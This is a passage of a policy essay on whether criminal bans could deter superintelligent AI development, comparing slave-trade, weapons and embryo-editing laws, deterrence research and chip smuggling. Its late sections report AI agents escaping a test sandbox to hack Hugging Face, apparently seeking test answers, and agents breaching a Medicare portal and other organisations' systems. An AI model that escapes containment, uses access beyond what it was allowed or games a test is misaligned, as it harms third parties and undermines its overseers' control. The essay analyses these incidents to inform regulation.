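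Companies began to appear as the tools improved. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three that in 2025 were considering editing embryos for pregnancies: Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who had spent six years in the field, told Undark that he had seen no sign of such a push before then. American law had not become more permissive. Since 2015 Congress had barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials of embryo editing, which need its approval. So technical difficulty or a lack of investors must explain part of the earlier restraint that people had credited to the ban.

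The ban still affected what the companies did. They kept to privately funded laboratory work on embryos, which is legal in much of the United States, while looking for a way around the ban. Jewish World Review reported that Bootstrap Bio's plans included human trials in Honduras, where it might avoid American rules. Business Standard (2025) reported that Preventive, which had raised about $30 million and whose backers include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also exploring other jurisdictions. R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist, told NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) that she was "very concerned about genome-editing tourism".

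Two of the three companies have since closed. A WIRED extract on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against such editing, cites money issues and internal conflict, reasons that had little to do with the police. Cathy Tie, a founder of Manhattan Genomics, started another company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. NPR found that it was testing editing tools on donated embryos in New York. Tie is for now trying to change the law rather than break it, and hopes to gather enough safety data to persuade Congress to lift the restriction on the FDA.

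Some couples want embryo editing, but demand may be small. Nicole Ezra, who has a hereditary disease that usually leads to bowel cancer, told NPR that several rounds of IVF had produced only one embryo without the mutation, and she miscarried. She and her husband have invested in Origin. Most couples with a hereditary disease can have a clinic screen their embryos and implant a healthy one. Hoodline (2025) reported that many scientists doubt whether editing is necessary.

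ASI would be a harder case for the law than cloning or embryo editing. AI companies already have paying customers, far more money than any embryo start-up, and products that improve every few months. Technical difficulty and weak demand have helped the bans on cloned and edited babies, but they would therefore help a criminal ban on ASI much less.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Legal text | Penalty | Who enforced it | What people did | What changed the outcome |
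|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American slave trade, 1820 | Slave trading is piracy | Death | Federal prosecutors, rarely | Kept trading for four decades | A new president and prosecutor in 1861 |
| Brazilian slave trade, 1830–31 | Treaty calls it piracy; statute bans imports | Prison and fines | Brazilian officials, rarely before 1850 | Landed over half a million people | British warships, then a law that Brazil enforced |
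| Biological weapons, 1972 | States must "prohibit and prevent" | None in the treaty | No inspectors | Soviet Union ran a secret programme | A defector and the fall of the Soviet Union |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | States must pass penal laws | Each state decides | OPCW inspectors and national prosecutors | Most members destroyed their stocks; Syria hid some | In Syria, the threat of air strikes |
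| Resolution 1540, 2004 | States must ban private groups' weapons | Each state decides | National authorities | Many states passed laws | Effect on weapons-making unknown |
| Embryo editing in China | Guidelines and a general medical offence | Three years for He; now up to seven | Police and courts, after the births | He implanted edited embryos | He's own announcement |
| Cloning in France, 2004 | Crime against the human species | 30 years; life for gangs | Prosecutors, with no known case | No confirmed clone | No change to explain |
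| Embryo editing in the US | FDA may not consider trials | General drug law | FDA | Legal laboratory work; plans to go abroad | Better tools and private money |

In these cases, changes in the chance of being caught or stopped explain more than the wording of the law or the size of the penalty. Slave traders continued even though they faced the death penalty, and gave up when warships blocked their ports. Soviet scientists worked on biological weapons for years in breach of a treaty that nobody could check. Whether the offender is a private person or a government matters almost as much. Prosecutors could reach Nathaniel Gordon and He Jiankui once their governments wanted to, but when a state broke its own promise, a defector had to expose it or other states had to threaten it with bombing.

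These cases are not a random sample, and a different selection could weaken the pattern. Illegal drugs are a counterexample. Governments have spent half a century catching traffickers and imprisoning them for long terms, yet the trade has survived, largely because new sellers replace those imprisoned. Only a handful of companies could attempt ASI today, so replacement would be less of a problem at first, but it would become more of one if training became cheaper.

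Successful deterrence also leaves no case to count. If a law persuaded 99 clinics out of 100 not to implant edited embryos, historians would write about the one that did. The American ban on importing slaves, which took effect in 1808, may be a success of this kind. American ships went on carrying captives to Cuba and Brazil, but modern estimates suggest that the number brought into the United States fell to a small fraction of its former level. This happened although enforcement was weak and the death penalty was not introduced until 1820. Many slaveholders had reason to support the ban, since it raised the price of the people they already held. Merchants who gave up the trade left no trial records, so no one can say how many did so because it had become a crime.

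## Experiments and field studies on domestic law

Researchers who study ordinary domestic laws can observe both the people who obey and those who offend, and can compare them with people under a different rule. But they mostly study minor conduct, such as not voting or collecting a child late from nursery, and few of the people involved would gain much by breaking the law.

### Duties with almost nothing behind them

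In 1951, five of Switzerland's 26 cantons fined citizens who failed to vote, usually one franc, or less than a dollar. Four of them later abolished the duty to vote and the fine. In *Is there an expressive function of Law?*, Funk (2004; final version 2007) compared turnout at national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999, controlling for lasting differences between cantons and the general decline in voting. Abolition reduced turnout by six to ten percentage points on average. The loss of a one-franc fine can hardly explain this drop, especially as turnout did not measurably rise when cantons introduced postal voting, which saved citizens far more trouble.

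The effect varied widely between cantons. Turnout fell by 16 to 18 percentage points in Aargau but did not detectably change in Zurich, where it was already low. In St Gallen it had dropped sharply before abolition, so the canton may have abolished the duty to vote because people had stopped voting. When Funk allowed each canton to follow its own trend, only the effect in Aargau remained clear.

Even a one-franc fine is more than a label, because a yearly bill reminded citizens of their duty and the officials who collected the fines knew who had not voted. Another eight cantons declared voting a duty but set no fine, which is much closer to a declaratory offence. Funk did not concentrate on them because their citizens might have forgotten that the duty existed.

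The Istanbul Convention obliges its members to prevent violence against women and prosecute offenders. Turkey joined in November 2011, passed tougher domestic penalties in March 2012, and withdrew from the treaty in March 2021 without changing those penalties. *The Signaling Value of Government Action* (Aşık and Mocan, 2024) used murders of men as a comparison and estimated that the withdrawal led to 70 more murders of women a year, mostly by their partners. It also estimated that joining had reduced murders of women by 25% and that the new penalties had reduced them by a further 50%.

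If these estimates are right, the treaty saved lives before any penalty changed, though the penalties saved more. But the penalties followed the treaty by less than four months, a short period for measuring the effect of the treaty alone. Police and prosecutors may also have pursued violent men less keenly after the withdrawal, despite ministers' promises. Aşık and Mocan accept this possibility but regard it as another response to the government's signal. Another version of the study, *The Signaling Value of Government Action*, draws on four datasets, including one from the police.

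The effects were larger in provinces where the governing parties had more support, perhaps because people take more notice of signals from leaders they trust. American AI executives who share President Trump's enthusiasm for superintelligence might therefore ignore a declaration from the United Nations.

### Rules that people choose for themselves

People may obey a weak rule more readily if they have voted for it. In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyran and Feld (2002) divided 102 Swiss students into groups of three and gave each student 20 points, worth about 45 cents apiece, to keep or put into a shared pot. Each member of the group received half a point for every point in the pot. A group did best if everyone contributed everything, but each student earned 10 points more by keeping all 20 than by contributing them. Anyone who contributed less than the full amount lost 4 points under a "mild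 law", which was too little to make contributing profitable, and 14 points under a "severe law".

When the experimenters imposed the rules, students contributed 30% of their points with no law, 38% under mild law and 93% under severe law. The difference between 30% and 38% could easily be due to chance. When students voted on mild law, they contributed 64% in groups that accepted it and 22% in groups that rejected it.

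Generosity among the law's supporters does not explain the difference, because once a group had accepted the law, its opponents contributed as much as its supporters. Students expected more from others who had voted for the law, and they contributed more when they expected more. The published version, *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent* (2006), reports the same conclusion.

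A UN declaration that American companies had opposed would resemble the imposed mild law. A ban that the leading companies had jointly requested would be more like the one students chose, though a company's support would be less informative than a student's vote. A student who planned to keep her points had no reason to vote for a fine she would have to pay, but an AI company could endorse an unenforced ban for the good publicity and then break it.

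Penalties can also help people coordinate without making cheating unprofitable. Iris Bohnet and Robert Cooter tested this in a game similar to the Assurance game, where everyone does best if everyone cooperates. They attached a 10% chance of losing 200 cents to the uncooperative choice and added 20 cents to its payoff to keep its average value the same. Players still cooperated significantly more often. This may partly be because many people dislike a small chance of a large loss, even when they are fairly compensated for it.

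McAdams and Nadler tested whether a suggestion could influence players whose interests conflicted. In their game, each of two players either insisted or gave way. If one insisted and the other gave way, the first got 2 and the second got nothing. If both gave way, each got 1, and if both insisted, each lost 1. Before some rounds, the experimenters spun a spinner that pointed to an outcome in which one player insisted and the other gave way. Players tended to follow the spinner, although they could see that it was random. Advice from another participant influenced players significantly more than the spinner only when the experimenters had chosen the adviser on merit.

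These results support the focal-point theory for disputes in which one side has to back down, such as two drivers meeting at a junction. A ban on ASI requires both sides to back down. That outcome is unstable in McAdams and Nadler's game, because a player who expects her rival to give way does better by insisting. The experiment is therefore better evidence that laboratories would follow a rule about which of them may run a licensed project than that they would follow a rule forbidding all of them to run one.

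A ban's effect would also have to last. In *Obligations and cooperative behaviour in public good games*, Galbiati and Vertova (2008) told players the minimum they were supposed to contribute to a shared pot, and varied this minimum while keeping marginal incentives the same. Players contributed more when the minimum was higher, but their contributions declined over time. Increasing the minimum partway through raised contributions only temporarily. In an earlier experiment, Galbiati and Vertova (2007) found that obligations changed what players expected of each other and also made them more willing to cooperate. If AI companies behaved similarly, governments might get a short-lived improvement each time they renewed a declaration against ASI.

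Some people seem to stop weighing consequences once they have a rule to follow. In *Norms as obligations*, Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025) asked people online to divide money when they did not know all the consequences but could look them up. Participants given an authoritative rule followed it without seeking information that they considered important when there was no rule. An engineer might likewise refuse to work on a forbidden project without studying the arguments about its risks. But participants followed the rule whatever it required, so an engineer might follow an employer's order just as readily.

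### How a legal limit changes judgement

*Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2023) studied real laws with exact limits, in experiments with 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China. Selling alcohol to someone a month under 18 does about as much harm as selling it to someone a month over, so if people judge the two sales very differently, the law is probably the reason. Participants rated how acceptable such actions were, and most could earn a bonus by matching the common view rather than giving their own.

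According to the 2021 working paper of the same title, ratings dropped sharply at the legal limit for selling alcohol to minors, having sex with minors and carrying undeclared cash through customs. The drop was smaller or absent for speeding and drink-driving. Ratings did not drop at arbitrary limits with no legal force. Lane and colleagues suggest that people judge a breach less harshly when it could be an accident or when the police would struggle to detect it.

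This strengthens the case for a threshold based on computing power. An executive can hardly call a large training run an accident, but if her model turns out to be good at hacking, she can plausibly say she didn't expect it, and her colleagues may forgive her. But the study measured what people thought others would approve of, not whether anyone obeyed the law.

Drink-driving law may have changed attitudes despite the weak result in the experiments. They could detect only a sudden change at the legal limit, whereas the law may have made all drinking before driving less acceptable. Works in Progress' *How the war on drunk driving was won* (2024) argues that deterrence helped create the norms that now restrain drivers. If so, drafters who hope to change attitudes to ASI would still need enforcement at first.

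### When a fine becomes a price

In an experiment published in 2000 as *A Fine Is a Price*, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten private nurseries in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the nurseries introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for parents who arrived more than ten minutes late. Lateness increased and eventually about doubled. When the nurseries dropped the fine, parents kept arriving late just as often.

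Before the fine, parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but afterwards they could treat her time as something they were paying for. Voters in Zurich may have reacted the same way when the canton raised its fine for not voting from one franc to ten. Funk found that larger fines went with lower turnout, but almost all the evidence came from that one canton, and she called the finding speculative.

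A much larger fine would presumably have made the parents arrive on time, but a fine that is large for a parent can be trivial for an AI company. A prison sentence or the forfeiture of a model is harder to regard as a price. The nursery experiment is therefore an argument for calling ASI development a crime rather than imposing a modest civil fine, but it involved only ten nurseries in one city, and nobody has tested the idea on companies of this size.

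### Certainty and severity

In a 2013 review of deterrence research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of punishment deters crime better than its severity. He noted that most of this evidence concerns the risk of arrest. Researchers know much less about whether offenders respond to a higher chance of prosecution or conviction after arrest. His review therefore gives more support to hiring AI inspectors than to hiring prosecutors.

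Nagin also distinguished between police officers who catch offenders and those who act as sentinels, deterring crime by their presence. A shopkeeper can deter a thief in the same way. An inspector stationed in a data centre would be a sentinel, and could be useful even if her country's courts were slow.

Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary came to a similar view in their 2017 review. In a separate study of American cities, they estimated that 10% more police reduced violent crime by about 3.4% and property crime by about 1.7%. Such estimates are hard to make because cities often hire police when crime is rising, which can make the extra officers look ineffective. Police also do much more than raise the chance of arrest, so the figures do not isolate the effect of certainty.

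Offenders' beliefs about their risk of punishment can change faster than the risk itself. Britain introduced roadside breath tests in October 1967, and the sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that deaths and serious injuries during weekend drinking hours initially fell by about two-thirds. The effect then faded, probably because drivers discovered how rarely the police tested anyone. Developers might be similarly cautious at first under a new AI agency, which would need to find a violation before that caution faded.

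The evidence on severity is more mixed than a simple slogan about certainty suggests:

- **Florida.** Punishment becomes much harsher when an offender turns 18. David Lee and Justin McCrary found only a 2% fall in the odds of offending at that birthday, and could rule out a fall of 11% or more.
- **California.** A third serious conviction could mean 25 years to life in prison. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared offenders who had two such convictions with offenders who had stood trial for a second but whom courts had convicted of something less serious. The threat reduced arrests by 17–20%.
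- **Italy.** A pardon in 2006 released thousands of prisoners on condition that anyone who reoffended within five years would serve the rest of the old sentence too. Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova found that each extra month of this threatened sentence reduced reoffending by 1.3%.

The Italian prisoners knew exactly how much time they risked, while many teenagers in Florida probably had only a vague idea of what would change at 18. In a study published in 2005, Gary Kleck and colleagues interviewed 1,500 people in large American counties and found almost no relationship between how severely local courts punished crime and how severely people thought they did. A longer sentence can't deter people who don't know about it, but an AI executive's lawyers would tell her about it before she approved a project's budget.

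### Companies and their managers

Sally Simpson, Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues published systematic reviews of corporate crime deterrence in 2014 and 2016. They found small or inconsistent effects when governments relied on a single measure, such as a new law or harsher punishment. Combinations of measures, such as regular inspections together with advice and penalties, had better results. Many of the studies were weak, partly because researchers usually learn about corporate crime from enforcement records, which show more violations when inspectors visit more often.

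Penalising one company can deter others. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. In the year after regulators fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds, mostly because other mills concluded that the regulator was serious. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect, which suggests that official disapproval alone may not deter companies. However, there were many mills, and regulators could fine them every year. An AI regulator would oversee only a handful of companies, and might have no chance to penalise one before another finished building ASI.

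Lawmakers often threaten managers personally as well as fining their companies. In a 2007 survey for Britain's competition authority, companies ranked criminal penalties as the strongest deterrent to price-fixing, ahead of disqualification, bad publicity and fines. Price-fixing had been punishable in Britain by up to five years in prison since 2003, but nobody had yet been imprisoned under that law. Either the criminal label itself worried managers, or they overestimated the risk of conviction. The survey also recorded only what managers said would deter them.

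More direct evidence comes from Nevada, which sharply limited the personal liability of company directors and officers in 2001. Michal Barzuza and David Smith found that companies incorporated there were 30–40% more likely than others to publish accounts that they later had to correct. Part of this difference arose because companies that wanted lax rules moved to Nevada. The comparison also concerns civil lawsuits rather than prison.

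The threat of personal punishment affects managers differently. Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson gave business students descriptions of corporate crimes and asked how likely they would be to commit them. Students who thought a crime was seriously wrong hardly considered the penalties, while students with weaker moral objections responded more to them. An executive who thinks ASI will cure diseases may feel no guilt about building it. In that case, as with the students who had weak objections, only penalties could deter her. However, the study measured what students said they would do in hypothetical cases, and they were not running real companies.

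### Why conspirators confess

Price-fixing cartels are hard to detect because their members keep no public records and their customers may not know they are overpaying. In 1993 the US Department of Justice promised automatic immunity to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation began, and also protected its employees if they cooperated. Applications for immunity rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

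Leniency raises the chance of detection by making conspirators afraid of each other. Suppose two companies fix prices, and the head of one thinks there is a 10% chance that investigators will discover the cartel on their own. Without leniency, neither company has much reason to confess, because it would be punished too. With leniency, she has to worry that the other company will confess first. If she puts that chance at 30%, her total risk of exposure is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7), or 37%, even though the government has hired no more investigators. Her best protection may be to confess before the other company does, or never to join the cartel.

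A cartel member that confesses first can be punished much more lightly than one that confesses late. In the vitamin cartel that American prosecutors broke up in 1999, the French company Rhône-Poulenc received immunity for cooperating. Its Swiss partner Roche paid a $500 million fine, and some of its executives went to prison.

Nobody knows how many cartels remain hidden, so more confessions could mean either that leniency is working or that there are more cartels. Nathan Miller (2009) reasoned that if leniency both exposes old cartels and discourages new ones, discoveries should rise at first and then fall below their earlier level. He found this pattern after the American leniency reform, though discoveries could also have fallen because cartels got better at hiding.

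In a laboratory market experiment published in 2015, Maria Bigoni and colleagues found that when the first member to confess got immunity, large fines strongly deterred players from forming cartels, even if the authorities had no chance of finding one themselves. Without leniency, the probability of detection mattered more. Leniency therefore creates an important exception to the rule that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, because a harsh penalty makes each conspirator more afraid that another will confess. In an earlier experiment, however, the same researchers found that leniency made the surviving cartels more stable.

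A secret ASI project might involve only one company, so no partner company could report it, but many insiders could. If 200 people know about the project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. As companies use AI to do more of their research, they may need fewer people, which would leave fewer potential informants.

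Immunity needs to cover people who took part in the offence. The whistleblower protection in ControlAI's draft might exclude an engineer who knowingly helped build the system, even though she would probably have the best evidence. Cartel leniency is designed to protect guilty people because only they know what happened.

Rewards for whistleblowers would also help. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large American corporate frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. An AI engineer with valuable shares in her company might need an unusually large reward, because reporting the project could make those shares worthless.

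### Students, burglars and billionaires

The students in Tyran and Feld's experiment earned about $16 each for 80 minutes' work. They were anonymous and played only once, so their choices could not affect their reputations or careers. An AI executive could gain billions from breaking a ban, which would easily outweigh the kind of reluctance to break rules that made students obey one backed by a small fine. The laboratory results on unenforced rules are therefore weak evidence that a criminal label would deter an executive.

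The findings may apply better to her employees, most of whom have less to gain and could find another well-paid job. The Swiss voters and Turkish husbands were also ordinary people making decisions outside a laboratory. But a company intending to defy the law could recruit engineers who disagreed with the law, and its staff would then respond less to the label than the average person.

The finding that certainty matters should carry over better, but an executive, unlike a burglar, can spend heavily on secrecy, divide the work so that few employees understand it, and lobby politicians to cut the inspectors' budget. A regulator would have to keep increasing its efforts to maintain the same chance of detection.

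The severity of the punishment could matter more for her than for the teenagers in Florida. She is probably older, plans years ahead and has a comfortable life to lose. Raising the penalty from a fine to a few years in prison would probably deter her more than raising it from 20 years to life, because a few years would already end her career.

Leniency relies on insiders' fear of one another and of prison. That fear could be strong even in a very rich company. It would be weakest in a small team that sincerely believed in its work, and such a team is also among the most likely to attempt a forbidden project.

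## What AI companies and chip smugglers have done under legal threat

Anyone who wilfully sells advanced AI chips to China without a licence already risks up to 20 years in prison under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the same maximum as in the American superintelligence bill. Chip smuggling is probably the closest existing crime to building a forbidden AI system. A smuggler can make far more from one deal than the people studied in most deterrence research could gain from breaking a rule.

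### The trade in banned chips

The US Commerce Department restricted exports of the best AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Smuggling seems to have been rare at first. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Smugglers used shell companies and labelled shipments as tea or toys.

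Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers started with public allegations, which covered nearly 300,000, and adjusted for false claims and undiscovered cases. They then combined the result with a separate estimate of how much Chinese dealers were selling.

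None of this shows a smuggler's chance of being caught. The researchers had to assume that about 25% of smuggling comes to light, based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The chance of prison must be lower, because many discoveries never lead to a conviction. Two sets of allegations make up almost 90% of the known volume, and only one of them comes from an indictment.

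EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) described five American prosecutions. In the largest, prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. He pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reported that the conspirators allegedly used a hair dryer to peel stickers off real Nvidia products, then stuck them on dummy servers to fool compliance officers.

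Punishment has been slow and, in at least one case, light. In October 2026, authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a Californian computer company, over servers worth more than $300 million. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* dates the alleged smuggling to 2023 and 2024, roughly two to three years before his arrest. In June a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). That was about a twentieth of the maximum, though one sentence can't show what smugglers usually get.

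Enforcers also had little money. CNAS estimated that smugglers in three reported cases had made about $140 million, while the annual budget for enforcing all American export controls was about $55 million. The maximum sentence stayed at 20 years, yet smuggling appears to have grown enormously. This fits research on other crimes, which finds that the certainty of punishment usually matters more than its severity. But smuggling also became more profitable when further restrictions in April 2025 made banned chips more valuable, and Epoch AI partly attributes that year's increase in smuggling to this.

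### The smuggling that did not happen

Nobody can count the dealers who turned down Chinese orders for fear of prison, so the amount of smuggling the law deterred is unknown. There are indirect signs that it deterred a good deal. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules, and China imported almost $18 billion of them before the April 2025 restrictions. Smuggled chips can also cost one and a half to two times the normal price. If selling them were safe and easy, more dealers would presumably enter the trade and push the price down, although part of the markup pays for middlemen and false paperwork.

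A leading AI company is more like Nvidia than like a small trader with a shell company. It has a valuable lawful business to lose, many employees who could report a crime, and lawyers who check what it sells. The smuggling figures may therefore understate how well criminal law would deter the main developers of ASI. The Super Micro case weakens this argument, since the accused helped to found a large, established company.

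The US government has also sent mixed signals about whether these exports are wrong. In 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip more powerful than the H100s that Lui is accused of smuggling. A dealer could reasonably conclude that the offence was a matter of trade policy and might soon disappear. An ASI ban that presidents kept relaxing would have the same trouble convincing people that building ASI is wrong.

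Export law already covers some AI models as well as chips. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because they were so good at hacking. A company that wilfully broke such a restriction could face the same criminal penalties as a chip smuggler. The restriction limits who may use the models but doesn't stop Anthropic from building better ones.

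### When AI agents broke into other people's systems

In 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, entered computers they had no permission to use. In the best-known case, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment. In July the agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days and thought the agent was looking for answers to its test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

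A month earlier, an OpenAI agent researching Australian medical spending had broken into a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests run by outside evaluators, and Meta reported a similar case, according to MeriTalk.

The legal response in the United States was quick but mostly civil. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation, which Solender and Curi first reported (*Scoop*, 2026).

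California sued two OpenAI organisations on 16 November, alleging that their poor safeguards were a public nuisance and broke the state's law on unfair competition. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had the same problem and that the suit appeared to single it out, CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has tested the allegations.

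California wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe at most $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count far more violations, for instance one for every customer OpenAI misled. The other remedies are more serious. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the state also wants a judge to order changes to the business and make OpenAI give up profits from the risky practices.

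### Whose intention was it?

By early December 2026 no prosecutor had publicly announced criminal charges over any of these break-ins. If a human employee had hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test, a prosecutor would have had an obvious defendant. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires someone to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation, and even its offence of recklessly causing damage requires intentional access.

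An AI model can't be a defendant, so prosecutors would need to prove a person's intent. OpenAI's staff had instructed their models to attempt "advanced exploitation", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. But the staff meant the attack to stay in the sandbox. A prosecutor might have a stronger case against an employee who saw the models attacking a real company and let them continue.

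In its complaint, California calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier escapes, according to Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. These allegations help a civil case about inadequate safeguards, but OpenAI could have foreseen the attack without intending it.

The same evidence would be more dangerous for an executive under a law that punished recklessness, as both AI bills would. Hawley has already called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", though not as a legal finding (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). After dozens of escapes, an executive could hardly claim she didn't know her agents might get out. She might still argue she had taken reasonable precautions, or that nothing in the escapes showed a risk of superintelligence.

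Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could be criminally charged, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The police later told parliament that they had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, OpenAI's agent had broken no current law, but that is hard to know without an investigation or a trial.

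The Australian government is now considering an offence of failing to prevent such incidents. Under Australia's existing law of this kind, which covers foreign bribery, a company is guilty if an employee or agent bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the directors wanted the bribe. A similar AI offence would remove the need to prove a guilty mind, but it might punish only the company. Edison reports in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* that the government has not yet decided how much knowledge or negligence prosecutors would have to show.

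### Pauses without a criminal ban

AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026, although no law made it a crime to continue. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. After another agent evaded internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused the training and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

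The August pauses came after the Alabama subpoena and the letter from the 15 attorneys general, so fear of civil liability may have contributed. Alarm at what the agents had done may also have contributed, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. The American superintelligence bill can't have been a reason, because its sponsors didn't announce it until 3 September.

These pauses were also limited. A company that stops for two weeks to repair its sandboxes falls only slightly behind its rivals, whereas a ban on ASI would require it to give up what may be its main goal. The pauses are good evidence that executives will accept a short delay after a frightening incident, but weak evidence that they would stop permanently.

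Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge was voluntary, so Anthropic could change it without anyone else's approval.

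The change looks like the behaviour of a developer in the Assurance game, who would hold back if her rivals did but won't do so alone, though a critic might also see it as proof that AI companies can't be trusted. Anthropic could not have repealed a statute, and a statute that bound its competitors would have removed the reason it gave for racing. The pledge failed because no rule covered everyone. This supports a binding law, but not necessarily a criminal one.

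### Would the threat of prosecution silence companies?

Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the events through documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the June breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed the agency that runs the portal, using an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later.

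An 84-day delay is bad, but a company that feared prosecution might never have sent the email. The American AI bill would discourage reporting further, because a company that reported a break-in by its own agent would be giving prosecutors evidence of a banned trait.

The best evidence on how punishment affects reporting comes from aviation. In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers after a near-disaster at Amsterdam's airport in 1998, and incident reports from Dutch controllers reportedly fell by about half. In 2001, Denmark's parliament made reporting compulsory and confidential, and protected controllers from punishment for most mistakes they reported promptly. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

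Denmark's rise in reports is far too large to be a coincidence, although it is hard to separate the effect of immunity from that of the duty to report. Still, the evidence from the two countries points in the same direction. More reports don't automatically mean safer flights, but regulators can't learn from mistakes they don't hear about.

There is less evidence from medicine. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, gave a patient the wrong drug, and the patient died. Vaught admitted the error, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. Nursing organisations warned that other nurses would hide their mistakes. The warning is plausible, but it came from people with an obvious interest in avoiding prosecution, and it isn't evidence of what nurses later did.

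An air traffic controller who reports a near miss has usually made an honest mistake, whereas an AI developer may have chosen to build the dangerous system. The American reporting scheme for pilots sensibly treats mistakes and deliberate acts differently. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental breach of the rules, but not for a deliberate one or for a crime.

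An AI law could follow this pattern by protecting developers who promptly report an unexpected capability and punishing those who hide it or keep using the system. Australia seems to be moving this way. Its government has accepted a recommendation to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also expects to give companies that report in time some protection from penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report break-ins by their agents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

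Mandatory reports could still complicate a criminal case. The US Constitution protects people, but not companies, from having to incriminate themselves. Congress could therefore force OpenAI to report an incident, but the engineer who caused it might refuse to explain what she did unless the law gave her immunity.

### The conditions for deterring an AI executive

AI meets some of the conditions for deterrence much better than others.

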